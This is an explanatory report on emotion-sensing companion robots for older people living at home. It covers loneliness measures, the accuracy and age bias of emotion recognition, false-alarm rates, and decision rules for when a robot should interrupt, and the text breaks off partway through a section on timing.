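# Emotion-sensing companion robots for older adults at home: loneliness, intrusion and privacy

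## What emotion-sensing home robots are, and what loneliness means

An emotion-sensing companion robot is a machine in someone's home that estimates how the person feels and uses the estimate to choose what to do next. Several companies aim these robots at older people who live alone. For example, a small robot on the counter might wish an 84-year-old widow good morning when she comes into her kitchen. She answers more briefly than usual and in a flatter voice. The robot's software rates her mood as probably low, and the robot asks whether she would like to ring her sister. She says no. The software logs the exchange, and her daughter may be able to read the log.

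That episode has five steps:

1. Sense: a microphone, camera, touch sensor or motion detector picks up signals.
2. Infer: software turns the signals into a guess about the person's state. When the guess concerns feelings, engineers call this emotion recognition, and it can draw on face, voice, words, body signals or behaviour.
3. Decide: the software weighs whether the guess justifies an interruption, and of what kind.
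4. Act: the robot speaks, lights up, suggests something or sends a message to a relative.
5. Record: the system stores some of what it picked up, guessed and did, and may pass it on.

Each step can go wrong separately. The microphone may capture the widow's voice perfectly, but the software may mistake a bad night for sadness. Or the software may be right that she is sad, but she may not welcome the suggestion.

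A service robot does useful tasks for people outside industrial production, and this report covers those used in the home. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for machines that do jobs such as delivering medication or disinfecting rooms, and classes companionship under "socially assistive robots". A companion robot is a physical robot meant to provide company, such as a talking device, a robot pet or a humanoid. Proactivity means acting without being asked, for example by greeting someone or sending an alert to a relative.

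A robot can be proactive without sensing emotion, though advertisements often mention both. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, has had a tabletop robot called ElliQ for about four years. *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes it greeting him in the morning, asking how he slept and perhaps suggesting a workout. Sometimes he has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. The robot only has to detect that he has entered the room to greet him, and a programmer could write the question about sleep in advance.

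### The main machines

The table sorts the better-known machines by what they sense and whether they start interactions.

| Machine | Form | What it senses | Does it start interactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARO | Furry robot seal | Touch, sound, light, temperature, posture | Seldom; it mostly responds to handling and voices |
| Joy for All pets | Toy-like cats and dogs | Touch and, depending on the model, light or sound | Seldom |
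| LOVOT | Warm, wheeled robot without speech | Touch, sound, faces, body heat | Yes, by rolling up to people |
| BOCCO emo | Small tabletop figure | Speech, plus signals from sensors around the home | Yes, with reminders and family messages |
| Hyodol | Soft doll with a child's voice | Touch, speech, movement nearby | Yes, with questions and reminders |
| ElliQ | Lamp-like device beside a touch screen | Presence, speech, camera images | Yes, often |
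| Stretch | Wheeled robot with a screen for a face | Its surroundings, spoken answers | Yes, with prompts through the day |

PARO, LOVOT and BOCCO emo come from Japan, and Hyodol comes from South Korea. *Dolls, humanoids and artificial caregivers* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes a doll similar to Hyodol in a Seoul nursing home, which asks a woman how she feels and encourages her to eat and take her medicine. A doll that asks relies on the woman to report her own feelings. Inferring them from her voice is harder and may happen without her knowledge.

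By its maker's account, ElliQ comes closest of the machines in the table to the full five steps. Dor Skuler, who runs the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, said that the device starts around 60% of its interactions (Wessling, 2025, *Emotional intelligence is ElliQ's core strength, says Intuition Robotics*). The company also says that ElliQ tracks subtle shifts in sleep, mood and daily activity and can alert relatives or clinicians (Oitzman and Demaitre, 2026, *Negotiating independence*). Neither article reports an independent check of how well the mood tracking works.

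The robots are also meant for different people. Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues (2026), in *Building a companion*, point out that the designers of PARO and the Joy for All pets wanted to calm older people with dementia, often in group care, whereas ElliQ's designers had isolated people living alone in mind. (Two of the paper's seven authors, including Skuler, work for Intuition Robotics.) Results from care homes do not carry over easily to private homes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that care homes usually have staff on site, while a private household may go a long time between visits. If a robot misjudges someone in a private home, nobody else may be around to notice.

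ElliQ is the most clearly established commercial product in late 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives the price in August as a subscription from $40 a month plus a $250 starting fee; AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* lists $60 a month and the same fee. Many users pay nothing, because public bodies such as New York's Office for the Aging supply the device free. In 2026, Washington State began to reimburse ElliQ through Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, according to Berlinger and colleagues. Involving a public payer raises a privacy question about who else may see the data. In October, Sealy Center on Aging's *The Future of Aging at Home Starts Here* (2026) introduced a Texas university programme that is evaluating how well home technologies address problems such as social isolation.

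PARO, the Joy for All pets, LOVOT, BOCCO emo and Hyodol all reached the market years before 2026. Robots that move around the home and do more than keep company are less established. *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (ABC News, 2026) describes a Stretch robot that rolls into a New Hampshire couple's living room several times a day to prompt the husband, who has dementia, to exercise, eat or drink. A university laboratory runs the pilot with federal research money.

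Humanoid companion robots have mostly not reached homes yet. The Chinese company UBTECH unveiled its life-size U1 series in May 2026 and had more than 10,000 pre-orders by August, according to a company vice-president cited in *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026). UBTECH also says its software recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy, but that figure means little without knowing whose faces and voices the company tested.

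The home robots that researchers have studied do not closely match those sold in shops. Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues (2026), in *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare*, found 39 studies in which people used social robots in real homes. Most involved older adults, and most used expensive, human-like robots rather than the cheap robot cat or the talking lamp.

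### Company is one thing, emotion sensing another

A robot can provide company without estimating anyone's mood. PARO, a robotic seal, moves and makes noises when someone strokes it. If its owner feels less lonely after a month, the cause may be the stroking, the novelty, or the visitors who came to see the robot. Emotion recognition cannot be the cause, because PARO responds to touch without it.

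If ElliQ's users become less lonely, the cause is harder to identify. The robot combines open conversation, games, reminders, video calls with relatives and, according to its maker, mood tracking. Any of these could be responsible, and so could the staff of the agency that delivered and supported the device. To isolate the effect of emotion sensing, researchers would have to give two groups the same robot, with the sensing switched on for only one group. To test proactivity, they would have to compare a robot that starts conversations with an otherwise identical one that waits for the user to start them.

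### Loneliness and social isolation

The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025), describes loneliness as the painful feeling that comes from a gap between the social connections a person wants and those they have. Social isolation is the objective lack of enough connections. Either can occur without the other. Living alone is also different from isolation, since someone who lives alone may see friends daily.

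In survey data, loneliness is only loosely related to objective social circumstances. *A Short Scale for Measuring Loneliness in Large Surveys* (Hughes, Waite and colleagues, 2004) compared the loneliness scores of 2,182 Americans, most of them over fifty, with facts such as marriage, living arrangements and volunteering. Every fact had some relation to loneliness, but none explained more than 5% of the variation in scores. The survey did not ask directly how often people saw their friends, so the true connection may be stronger. Even so, a week with few visitors would be a poor basis for a robot to judge that its owner is lonely.

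Loneliness comes in at least two kinds, a distinction the sociologist Robert Weiss drew in 1973. Emotional loneliness comes from lacking a close bond, such as with a spouse or confidant, and social loneliness from lacking a wider circle. Hughes and colleagues repeat Weiss's example of someone who follows a partner through a series of job transfers and may be content in one town but lonely in the next, still married but without friends nearby. A widower with a busy social life may have plenty of company but no close bond. A robot that talks with its owner every evening would be addressing a different problem from one that gets its owner to a bingo group.

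### How researchers measure loneliness

Most robot research that measures loneliness uses questionnaires, and the most common ones come from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). On the current 20-item UCLA Loneliness Scale, reproduced in PhenX Toolkit's *Protocol*, people rate how often they have certain feelings, from "never" (1) to "always" (4). One item is "How often do you feel that you lack companionship?" Nine items are positively worded, such as "How often do you feel that there are people you can turn to?", and the scorer reverses their numbers so that "always" counts as 1. Totals range from 20 to 80, and higher scores mean more loneliness. Russell (1996), in *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)*, found that answers to the items were highly consistent with one another (an internal consistency of 0.89 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect) and that scores a year apart correlated at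 0.73.

Twenty questions are too many for a telephone survey, so Hughes and colleagues cut an earlier version of the scale down to three, about how often the person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated from others. The answers are scored as "hardly ever" (1), "some of the time" (2) and "often" (3), so totals range from 3 to 9. In a Chicago sample of 229 people, the three items correlated at 0.82 with the full scale, partly because the full scale includes those items.

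Both scales avoid the word "lonely". The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS), in *Measuring loneliness* (2018), considers this an advantage because some people, perhaps especially older men, are reluctant to admit to loneliness. The ONS adds that the three-item scale has no accepted score above which a person is definitely lonely, and that it is not meant for diagnosing individuals. Researchers who use a threshold mostly set it above 4 or above 6, according to *Clinical relevance of loneliness in the treatment of depression*, so a person who scores 5 can count as lonely in one study but not in another.

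The choice of scale also matters for robots because a talking robot might plausibly provide "companionship", whereas many of the longer scale's items are about people, such as whether there are people to talk to or whether anyone really knows you well. A user could grow fond of a robot and report lacking companionship less often, yet have exactly as many people to turn to as before. That change would count for more on the short scale, where one step down on a single item is a sixth of the whole range, compared with a sixtieth on the long one. Neither total separates emotional from social loneliness, but the De Jong Gierveld scale, another common questionnaire, does.

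### How common loneliness is in later life, and what it does to health

In *Reducing social isolation and loneliness among older people*, WHO estimates that around 11.8% of older people are lonely, which is lower than its figure of about 16% for people of all ages. The rate is higher among adolescents, at 20.9%, according to a Euronews (2025) report on the same body of WHO work. Social isolation is more common than loneliness among older people, affecting an estimated 25 to 34% of them (WHO, 2026).

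Other estimates of loneliness in later life are much higher. *The unequal cognitive consequences of social disconnection* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 20 to 34%, and a meta-analysis covering six continents that found 26%. Much of the difference probably comes from how loneliness is measured. *Single-item versus scale* notes that reviewers have counted over 60 loneliness scales, with no agreed standard and varying cut-offs. *Prevalence of loneliness and social isolation among individuals with mild cognitive impairment* gives a pooled figure of 42.7% for people with dementia, for whom several of the robot pets are made.

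The WHO Commission on Social Connection, in *From loneliness to social connection* (2025), attributes 871,000 deaths a year to loneliness, an estimate for 2014 to 2019. WHO also reports that lonely people are twice as likely to become depressed, and links both loneliness and isolation to stroke, heart disease, diabetes and cognitive decline. In a meta-analysis of 86 studies that Xu and colleagues cite, lonely people died at a rate 14% higher than others over the follow-up period. The rate was 35% higher for socially isolated people and 21% higher for those living alone. Loneliness is also associated with a 26 to 31% higher risk of dementia.

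These are associations from observational studies. Illness can keep people at home, and early dementia can make them withdraw years before a diagnosis, so some of the association may arise because illness causes loneliness. Xu and colleagues say the figures do not establish that reducing loneliness would prevent dementia. The excess mortality is larger for isolation than for loneliness, so a companion robot that eases loneliness may not lengthen lives. A robot reduces isolation only if it leads its owner to ring or meet someone, and a person could feel less lonely with one while remaining just as isolated.

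## How a robot infers emotion, and how often it is wrong

To rate the widow's mood as probably low, the robot's software has to turn a recording into a fixed kind of output. Often the output is a label from a short list: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise or neutral. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the alternative, which is a position on two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal from deactivated to activated. For example, excitement and relaxation are both pleasant, but excitement is high in arousal and relaxation is low.

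Software learns to produce either output from labelled photographs and recordings. For posed photographs, the label is the expression the person was trying to show. For natural recordings, it is usually what several other people thought the speaker was feeling. An accuracy of 70% on these recordings means that the software agreed with those people 70% of the time, though the speaker may have felt something else.

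### The face

A camera captures images several times a second. Software finds the face in each image, crops and straightens it, and passes it to a neural network. Earlier systems measured muscle movements, such as a lowered brow or raised mouth corners, while newer networks mostly learn their own features from large collections of labelled internet photographs. The network scores each emotion on its list, and the highest-scoring emotion becomes the label.

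Software can recognise emotion well in posed studio photographs of faces. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, tested five freely available models on 2,052 such photographs of adults posing six expressions, including neutral. The best model labelled 92% of the young adults' faces correctly, and all five recognised happiness almost perfectly. Accuracy near the 90% that UBTECH advertises for its humanoids is therefore achievable on posed young faces, at least with a short list of emotions.

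Faces are harder to read in a kitchen. Even small differences in framing can matter. When Wang left a wider margin around each face, three of the five models lost 26 to 44 percentage points on the young adults, and two of those three stopped recognising happiness altogether. Talking also changes the shape of the mouth. In *Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults*, López Camuñas, Bustos and colleagues (2025) had to set a strict threshold on their smile detector so that it would not count speech as smiling. The general expression models they used were 63% accurate across eight expressions before the researchers applied them to older people.

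### The voice and the words

A microphone captures both the sound of the voice and the words. Software can extract pitch, loudness, speed and pauses from the sound. Many current systems instead use a large speech model, trained on many hours of recordings, to convert a few seconds of sound into a long list of numbers, which a smaller network maps to an emotion. A speech recogniser transcribes the words, and a language model rates the transcript as positive, negative or neutral, or assigns an emotion to it.

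Software finds it much harder to recognize emotion in natural speech than in acted speech. *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* drew 93 research teams, whose software had to assign emotions to podcast clips. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the three best systems on the eight-emotion version, which scored just over 0.41 on macro-F1. For each emotion, F1 combines the share of clips with that emotion that the software found and the share of clips it gave that label that were correct. Macro-F1 is the average over all eight emotions, and a perfect system would score 1. The winner of an earlier contest had reached about 0.35.

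The same system chose the right label 57% of the time on the recordings the team used for development, more than half of which were neutral or happy. Adding the transcript to one of the team's voice models raised its score slightly, from 0.383 to 0.402.

Even these modest scores leave out the most ambiguous speech. At least five people labelled each clip, and for about 19% of the training clips they did not settle on one emotion. The organisers dropped such clips from the test, according to *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025). A robot in the home will also hear speech this ambiguous.

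Emotion is also hard to infer from transcripts, because people often talk about unhappy things in ordinary words. López Camuñas and colleagues compared a Spanish text model's ratings of what older people said to an on-screen coach with human ratings. The model often labelled remarks as neutral when people had rated them negative. It was trained on social media, where people may write quite differently from how an 80-year-old talks about her diet.

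### Heart rate and other body signals

A watch can record the pulse, electrodes can record the heart's electrical activity, and a skin sensor can detect the slight sweating that comes with excitement or stress. A robot can also take readings without touching the person. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues (2026) pointed a small radar at 35 people aged 70 or over while they talked to a robot and to a human stranger. The radar detects tiny chest movements from breathing and heartbeat, and software uses them to calculate the average heart rate and how much it varies.

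Body signals indicate arousal better than valence, since both fright and delight can make the heart race. In Yamamoto and colleagues' experiment, heart rates were very slightly higher among people who had first been asked to think warmly about their families. The researchers suggested that this might reflect anxiety about the extra questions or pleasant excitement at the memories, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. In older people, beta blockers, pacemakers and irregular heart rhythms also change the heart rate for reasons unrelated to mood.

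### Daily behaviour

Motion sensors, door contacts and the robot's logs record when someone gets up, which rooms they use, whether they go out and how readily they answer. Software uses these records to calculate measures such as hours in bed or away from home, and compares them with the person's earlier weeks. It typically flags a departure from routine, which someone then has to interpret. A woman who stops using her kitchen may be depressed, but she may also have a cold, a broken cooker or a visiting daughter who brings her meals.

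With this channel, a robot may need weeks to establish what is normal for a person, whereas a face or voice model produces a guess within seconds. The channel is therefore unsuitable for deciding whether to speak now, but more suitable for noticing lasting changes.

### Combining the channels

Software can combine channels in two basic ways. It can estimate the emotion from each channel separately and then take a weighted average of the estimates, or it can merge the numbers from all channels first and make a single estimate. Merging first lets the network learn combinations, such as a cheerful sentence in a flat voice, but it needs more training data.

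Fournier, Azzakhnini and colleagues (2026), in *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition*, used the averaging method. They recorded 52 young adults doing memory and attention exercises with an on-screen assistant operated by a hidden experimenter, and added these recordings to earlier ones of older people in the same set-up. Besides emotion labels, the software predicted ratings on five scales based on how people appraise events: how unexpected an event is, how pleasant it is, whether it helps with what the person wants, whether they can cope with it, and how aroused they are.

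The team scored predictions from 0, for no agreement with human raters, to 1, for perfect agreement. For the five scales in young adults, predictions scored 0.26 from words alone, 0.18 from either voice or video alone, and 0.37 from all three together. For emotion labels such as "frustrated" and "relaxed", adding voice and video to the words left the score at 0.25.

### What large language models have changed

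Older systems could handle only the kinds of input and the emotions they were trained on. A multimodal large language model can take in video, sound and text together, follow an instruction in ordinary language, and answer with a label, a rating or a paragraph. It can describe mixed feelings and use background facts, such as that a user's husband died in March. Wu and colleagues also describe systems that use earlier conversations or sample recordings of the same speaker. Some systems give reasons for their answers, but the stated reasons may not be what produced the answers.

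Accuracy varies a great deal with the test:

- Jia, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Face Is Not All You Need*, gave seven general models 2,000 clips from social media and existing video collections, with seven emotions to choose from. With picture and sound intact, the best model was right 51% of the time; guessing would give about 14%. On clips without facial detail or sound, the best score was 41%.
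- *EmoS* (2026) used 800 clearer samples. Google's Gemini 3 was right 61% of the time, and a version of the Chinese model Qwen 3 that had extra training on emotions reached 70%.
- *Emotion-LLaMAv2 and MMEVerse* (2026) reports 79% for a specialist emotion model on a set of tests called MER-UniBench.

These results are not directly comparable because the clips, emotion lists and scoring differ. Jia and colleagues tested mostly small, cheap versions of models, so the strongest current models may well do better. But specialist training still seems to matter. Wu and colleagues find that general commercial models do worse than small specialist networks on conventional emotion datasets but are competitive on newer tests designed for language models.

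For a home robot, the kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. In *EmoS*, the specially trained Qwen model detected more of the emotions that were present but also reported more that were absent. Gemini reported emotions less readily and missed more of the rarer ones. In Jia and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash had the best overall score but still labelled about a third of the neutral clips as emotional.

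### Whether expressions reveal feelings

All of this assumes that feelings produce fairly reliable signs. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a long review of the evidence, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues disputed this assumption for facial expressions. To infer anger from a scowl, angry people would have to scowl most of the time, and people who are not angry would have to scowl rarely. The researchers found that neither condition holds well enough. On average, adults scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry, and they also scowl when they are confused or concentrating. How people show a given emotion also varies with culture and situation.

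Faces carry some information about emotion, and nobody in this dispute denies it. People smile when happy more often than chance would predict. Critics object to treating a facial movement as a readout of an inner state, which a label of "sad" on a carer's screen would suggest it is.

Yamamoto and colleagues found that their face software often labelled older participants "sad" or "disgusted" when, on the video, they were usually trying to understand a question or think of an answer. Concentration lowers the brow, and so do some negative emotions. A robot that asks questions could therefore cause the expression it records as sadness.

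Defenders of emotion recognition reply that a good system does not rely on the face alone, and there is some evidence that other signals help. In Jia and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Flash was right about 51% of the time on clips with blurred facial detail, but only 38% when the sound was also missing, so the voice evidently added information that the blurred face lacked. Context can also prevent mistakes. For example, if the robot has just asked a difficult question, its software could give less weight to a lowered brow.

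When López Camuñas and colleagues compared what older people said with what their faces showed, the two channels agreed only weakly. If one channel indicates sadness and another indicates nothing, the software needs a way to choose between them, and the right choice may differ from person to person. Context can also mislead, since a model with information about a bereavement may mistake tiredness in a person's voice for grief.

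Most tests use observers' judgements as the right answer, so a system could score perfectly and still share every mistake that observers make. This problem may be especially bad for sadness. In Fournier and colleagues' recordings of young adults, six trained raters agreed on the presence of 22 out of 23 emotions more often than chance would predict. The exception was "sad", which was also the rarest label, perhaps because memory exercises do not make many students sad. Such labels are a poor foundation for a robot meant to notice low spirits. A stronger test would ask people how they felt at the time and compare their answers with the software's guess. Some datasets of body signals do this, but it is uncommon for faces and voices.

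Barrett and colleagues' objection seems to me the better supported of the two positions as far as the face alone is concerned.

It is less clear how well emotion can be inferred from face, voice, words and context together, because so few tests have compared the inferred emotion with what people said they felt.

### Older faces and voices

Most training photographs show younger adults, so models are less accurate for older people. All five models in Wang's test were 12 to 15 percentage points less accurate for people aged 69 to 80 than for those aged 19 to 31. The best model's accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, and the worst's from 62% to 47%.

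Older faces are somewhat harder for people to read too. Human raters' accuracy fell from 85% to 76%, and older raters were no better with faces of their own age. But the models made some errors that people rarely make. The two trained on a collection called AffectNet misread older people's neutral faces as sad or angry 62% of the time, though they were right about young neutral faces more than 90% of the time. The three models trained on a different collection were more accurate on neutral faces, but missed much of the fear, disgust and anger in older faces.

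In *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly*, Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2025) describe a 2021 test of four commercial systems, whose "angry" and "neutral" labels were correct less often for older faces. López Camuñas and colleagues found that their models often labelled older Spanish speakers "sad" when human annotators had called the same faces neutral. A home camera mostly records faces at rest, so this error could matter more than all the others.

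Wang also found that retraining only the last layer of each network, the part that turns features into a label, on photographs of 36 older people cut the age gap to about 4 points or less. The earlier layers were evidently detecting the relevant details in older faces, but the last layer was mislabelling them. The retraining and the test both used posed photographs from one studio, so the gain might be smaller in someone's home.

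Fournier and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They trained their software on older adults in the same situation, which mayஎxplain why it predicted older adults' emotions better than young adults', an apparent contradiction of Wang's finding. When they trained it on one age group and tested it on the other, its predictions of emotion labels fell to chance for young people and gave no clear result for older ones. Its predictions of appraisal scales transferred better between age groups. Accuracy seems to depend on whether the software has learned from people like the user, which a buyer has little means of finding out.

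There is less evidence about older voices. Voices tend to become hoarser, quieter and slower with age, and a system trained on podcasts might misclassify some of these changes as low mood. Feng and colleagues did not include the speaker's age in their system, and suggested that adding it might improve the system.

### Illness, hearing loss and culture

Several conditions common in later life alter the signals a robot uses to infer emotion. Parkinson's disease can make the face stiff and the voice quiet and monotonous, so a contented person may look and sound sad. A stroke can weaken one side of the face or make words hard to find, and some survivors have bouts of crying or laughter that do not match their feelings. Dementia can cause long pauses and apathy, which resemble sadness, though the person may not be sad. It can also leave a distressed person unable to say what is wrong.

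Someone with hearing loss may mishear the robot and answer late, too loudly or off the point. The software may then treat the answer as a sign of confusion or irritation.

The rate of such errors is hard to estimate, partly because researchers tend to exclude these people. Yamamoto and colleagues, for example, accepted only participants without dementia or hearing impairment. Comparing people with their own past rather than with an average face would help with a stable condition, such as an old facial weakness, but less with Parkinson's disease or dementia, where the person's normal state keeps changing.

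Culture and language affect both how people express emotion and how annotators label it. Annotators of the Spanish recordings used the category "pensive", which the face models did not have, and the models mostly classified pensive faces as sad or neutral. A company that sells the same robot in Japan, Korea and the United States would need to check its software separately in each country.

### Why a sad moment is a poor sign of loneliness

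Even if the software is right that the widow is sad this morning, her sadness is weak evidence that she is lonely. She may be sad because of a news story. An emotion may pass in minutes, whereas loneliness scores taken a year apart are strongly related, as the previous section described. A lonely man may also be cheerful whenever the robot observes him, because it observes him most closely while it is keeping him company. Yamamoto and colleagues' participants smiled at the robot about as often as at the human stranger, and people can smile just to be polite.

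Detecting loneliness therefore needs either longer observation or different questions. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* (2025) cites work by Badal and colleagues as an example of predicting loneliness from speech. Badal's team interviewed 80 residents of a retirement community in California and analysed the transcripts. When loneliness was judged from the interview itself, 94% of the people whom the software classed as lonely were lonely. The interviewers had asked directly about loneliness, which makes that result less impressive. When loneliness was measured on the UCLA scale, the figure was 76%, and the software found only 57% of the lonely people. A robot that overhears only everyday conversation would have much less to go on.

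In *A Smart-Home System to Unobtrusively and Continuously Assess Loneliness in Older Adults*, Austin and colleagues (2016) put motion and door sensors in the homes of 16 older people for up to eight months and also monitored their telephone and computer use. People who spent more time out of the house tended to be less lonely. The system's predictions correlated with the participants' own reports of loneliness at 0.48, accounting for a little under a quarter of the variation. The sample was very small, and a correlation of that size allows large errors about any one person. Loneliness can also be assessed without sensors, using a short scale of three questions.

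### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector with good accuracy can be wrong most of the times it reports distress. Suppose a person is distressed in 5 out of 100 five-minute periods in a day, and the detector catches 80% of the distressed periods and correctly identifies 90% of the calm ones. These numbers are invented, but they assume a more accurate detector than the tests above found.

The detector flags 4 of the 5 distressed periods and wrongly flags 10% of the 95 calm ones, which is 9 or 10. Only 4 of its 13 or 14 flags are therefore right, or about 30%. Most are wrong because calm periods are so much more common that even a small error rate among them produces more flags than the distressed periods do.

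The result depends far more on how the detector handles calm periods than on how much distress it catches:

| Distressed periods in 100 | Distress caught | Calm periods passed | Flags raised | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 90% | 13.5 | 30% |
| 5 | 100% | 90% | 14.5 | 34% |
| 5 | 80% | 99% | 5 | 81% |
| 1 | 80% | 90% | 10.7 | 7% |
| 5 | 80% | 38% | 62.9 | 6% |

The last row uses the rate at which two of Wang's models misread older neutral faces as sad or angry. A robot using either model would flag more than half of the day. The fourth row describes a more contented person, for whom nearly every flag would be false.

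Overall accuracy does not show any of this. The detector in the first row is right about 90% of the time, counting calm and distressed periods together. A detector that never raised a flag would be right 95% of the time but would miss every case of distress. A family therefore cannot work out from a manufacturer's accuracy figure how many alerts will be real, unless the company also gives the rate of false alarms and says how common distress was in its test.

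A robot could reduce false alarms by waiting for a second flag before it responds. If each error were independent of the last, requiring two flags in a row would raise the share of correct flags from 30% to about 77%, but the robot would catch 64% of distress instead of 80%. The errors described above are mostly not independent, however. A stiff face, a hoarse voice or a habit of frowning while thinking is still there five minutes later, so the detector may make the same mistake about the same person all day. Some of the models in Wang's test were also more overconfident about older faces than about young ones, so the robot can't reliably use their confidence scores to decide when to hold back.

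## How a robot decides when to speak up

When the software rates the widow's mood as probably low, the robot can respond in many ways, most of them milder than contacting her daughter. The table ranks these responses by intensity.

| Rung | Example in the widow's kitchen | If the robot has misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | The robot does nothing | She misses help she wanted |
| Signal availability | It turns slightly towards her or lights up | She ignores it |
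| Greet | It says good morning | She feels she ought to answer |
| Ask | It asks how she slept | She has to answer or dodge the question |
| Suggest | It proposes ringing her sister | She has to turn the idea down |
| Act | It starts playing music | She has to stop the music |
| Alert someone else | It messages her daughter | Her daughter worries and rings to check |

The table's order is approximate. Asking her whether she is lonely may be more intrusive than playing music, and a tenth greeting in one morning may annoy her more than a single suggestion. But mistakes generally get harder to undo towards the bottom of the table. For example, the robot cannot take back an alarming message once her daughter has read it.

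Researchers grade proactivity in several ways. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) comes closest to this ladder, letting an AI agent that supports a person remain silent, inform, remind, challenge, protect, execute or escalate. *PASK* (2026) limits a language-model assistant to silence, a quick explanation, or fuller help that draws on stored memories. *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Baraglia and colleagues that compared having a robot help when the user asked, when there was a sign that the user needed help, or whenever it could.

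*Does It Affect You?* (2022) uses a ten-level scale of robot autonomy rather than intrusiveness. At the lower levels a person controls the robot, and at the highest the robot does the whole task and the person supplies only a general goal. A robot could therefore rank high on autonomy without ever starting a conversation.

Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, grade robots by how much they have to work out for themselves. At level 0, the robot is given the person's goal and how the person will pursue it. At level 1 it is given only the goal, and at level 2 neither. Greeting the widow and messaging her daughter are both level 2 when nobody has asked for them, though the consequences differ greatly.

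### The threshold for acting

The basic rule for when to act comes from office software. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the user or the software can start an action.

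The software either acts or does not, and the user either wants help or does not, which gives four possible outcomes. Horvitz assigns each outcome a value. The expected value of either choice, acting or not acting, is the average value of its two outcomes, weighted by the probability that the user wants help. The software should act when acting has the higher expected value.

The rule becomes simpler if we consider only differences. Let p be the probability that the person wants help. Let B be the benefit of helping someone who wants it, compared with staying silent, and let C be the cost of bothering someone who does not. The robot should act when

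p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (B + C) > C, so the robot should act when p is above

C / (B + C)

The table applies this rule to the widow, with p at 0.30 throughout. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Action | B | C | Threshold | At p = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greet her | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | Go ahead |
| Greet her after several interruptions | 3 | 2 | 0.40 | Stay silent |
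| Call her daughter because she seems sad | 3 | 12 | 0.80 | Do not call |
| Call her daughter because she may have fallen | 100 | 12 | 0.11 | Call |

The same estimate can justify a greeting but not a call to her daughter, because an unnecessary call does much more harm. The second row shows how earlier interruptions can make another one more disruptive, until even a greeting is not worthwhile. In the last row, the robot should call even though a fall is fairly unlikely, because help after a fall is so valuable. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for robots that interact with people, likewise requires a robot that recognises a fall risk to alert a caregiver promptly, without being asked.

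Asking first is often better than either calling or doing nothing. Suppose the robot asks the widow whether to ring her daughter. If she wants the call, asking is slightly less useful than simply ringing, so let B be 2.5. If she doesn't, she only has to say no, so let C be 1. The threshold is then about 0.29, and the robot should ask. With these numbers, calling without asking is better only when p is above about 0.96. Horvitz therefore gives the software two thresholds. It stays silent below the lower one, asks between them, and acts above the upper one.

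### What the rule leaves out

In the rule, p is the probability that the widow wants this particular help, not the probability that she is sad. In the previous section's example, about 30% of the detector's distress flags were right. If she would welcome a greeting in only half of her truly sad moments, those moments contribute 0.15 to p, which is below the greeting's threshold. She might also enjoy a greeting when she is cheerful, so even a robot with an excellent mood detector could be bad at estimating p.

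B and C are also hard to measure, and they vary. Horvitz notes that an unwanted interruption is worse when someone is concentrating on something else, while failing to help can be worse when the person is in a hurry. LookOut let users set the values or just choose the two thresholds. A companion robot could offer a similar setting, ranging from quiet to talkative.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) includes two kinds of benefit, immediate help with a task and long-term effects that the user endorses. It weighs these against interruption, the burden of answering questions, mistakes that someone has to undo, and loss of privacy. The framework also allows a separate limit on the chance of a severe loss, so that many small benefits cannot outweigh a small risk of disaster.

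Another weakness of the simple rule is that it considers one interruption at a time. Twenty greetings might each be slightly worthwhile but exhausting together. One solution is an interruption budget, which *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) tests on language-model agents. The paper limits how often an agent asks and also measures how much of the user's attention its questions take. Each question counts for a base amount, plus more if it is hard to answer and more again if the agent could have done without it. By that measure, asking the widow to rate her mood on five scales takes much more of her attention than asking how she slept.

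*Holistic care system based on affective and proactive robots for older adults* (Hervás, Villa and colleagues, 2024) describes a home robot that intervenes on its own initiative while "always ensuring non-intrusiveness". No robot that acts on uncertain guesses can guarantee this. With a threshold of 0.25, up to three in four greetings can be unwanted. Whether that is acceptable depends on how little harm an unwanted greeting does.

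### Judging a good moment

A robot also has to choose when to speak. It can use at least four kinds of information:

- Presence: is the person in the room and awake, and is anyone else there?
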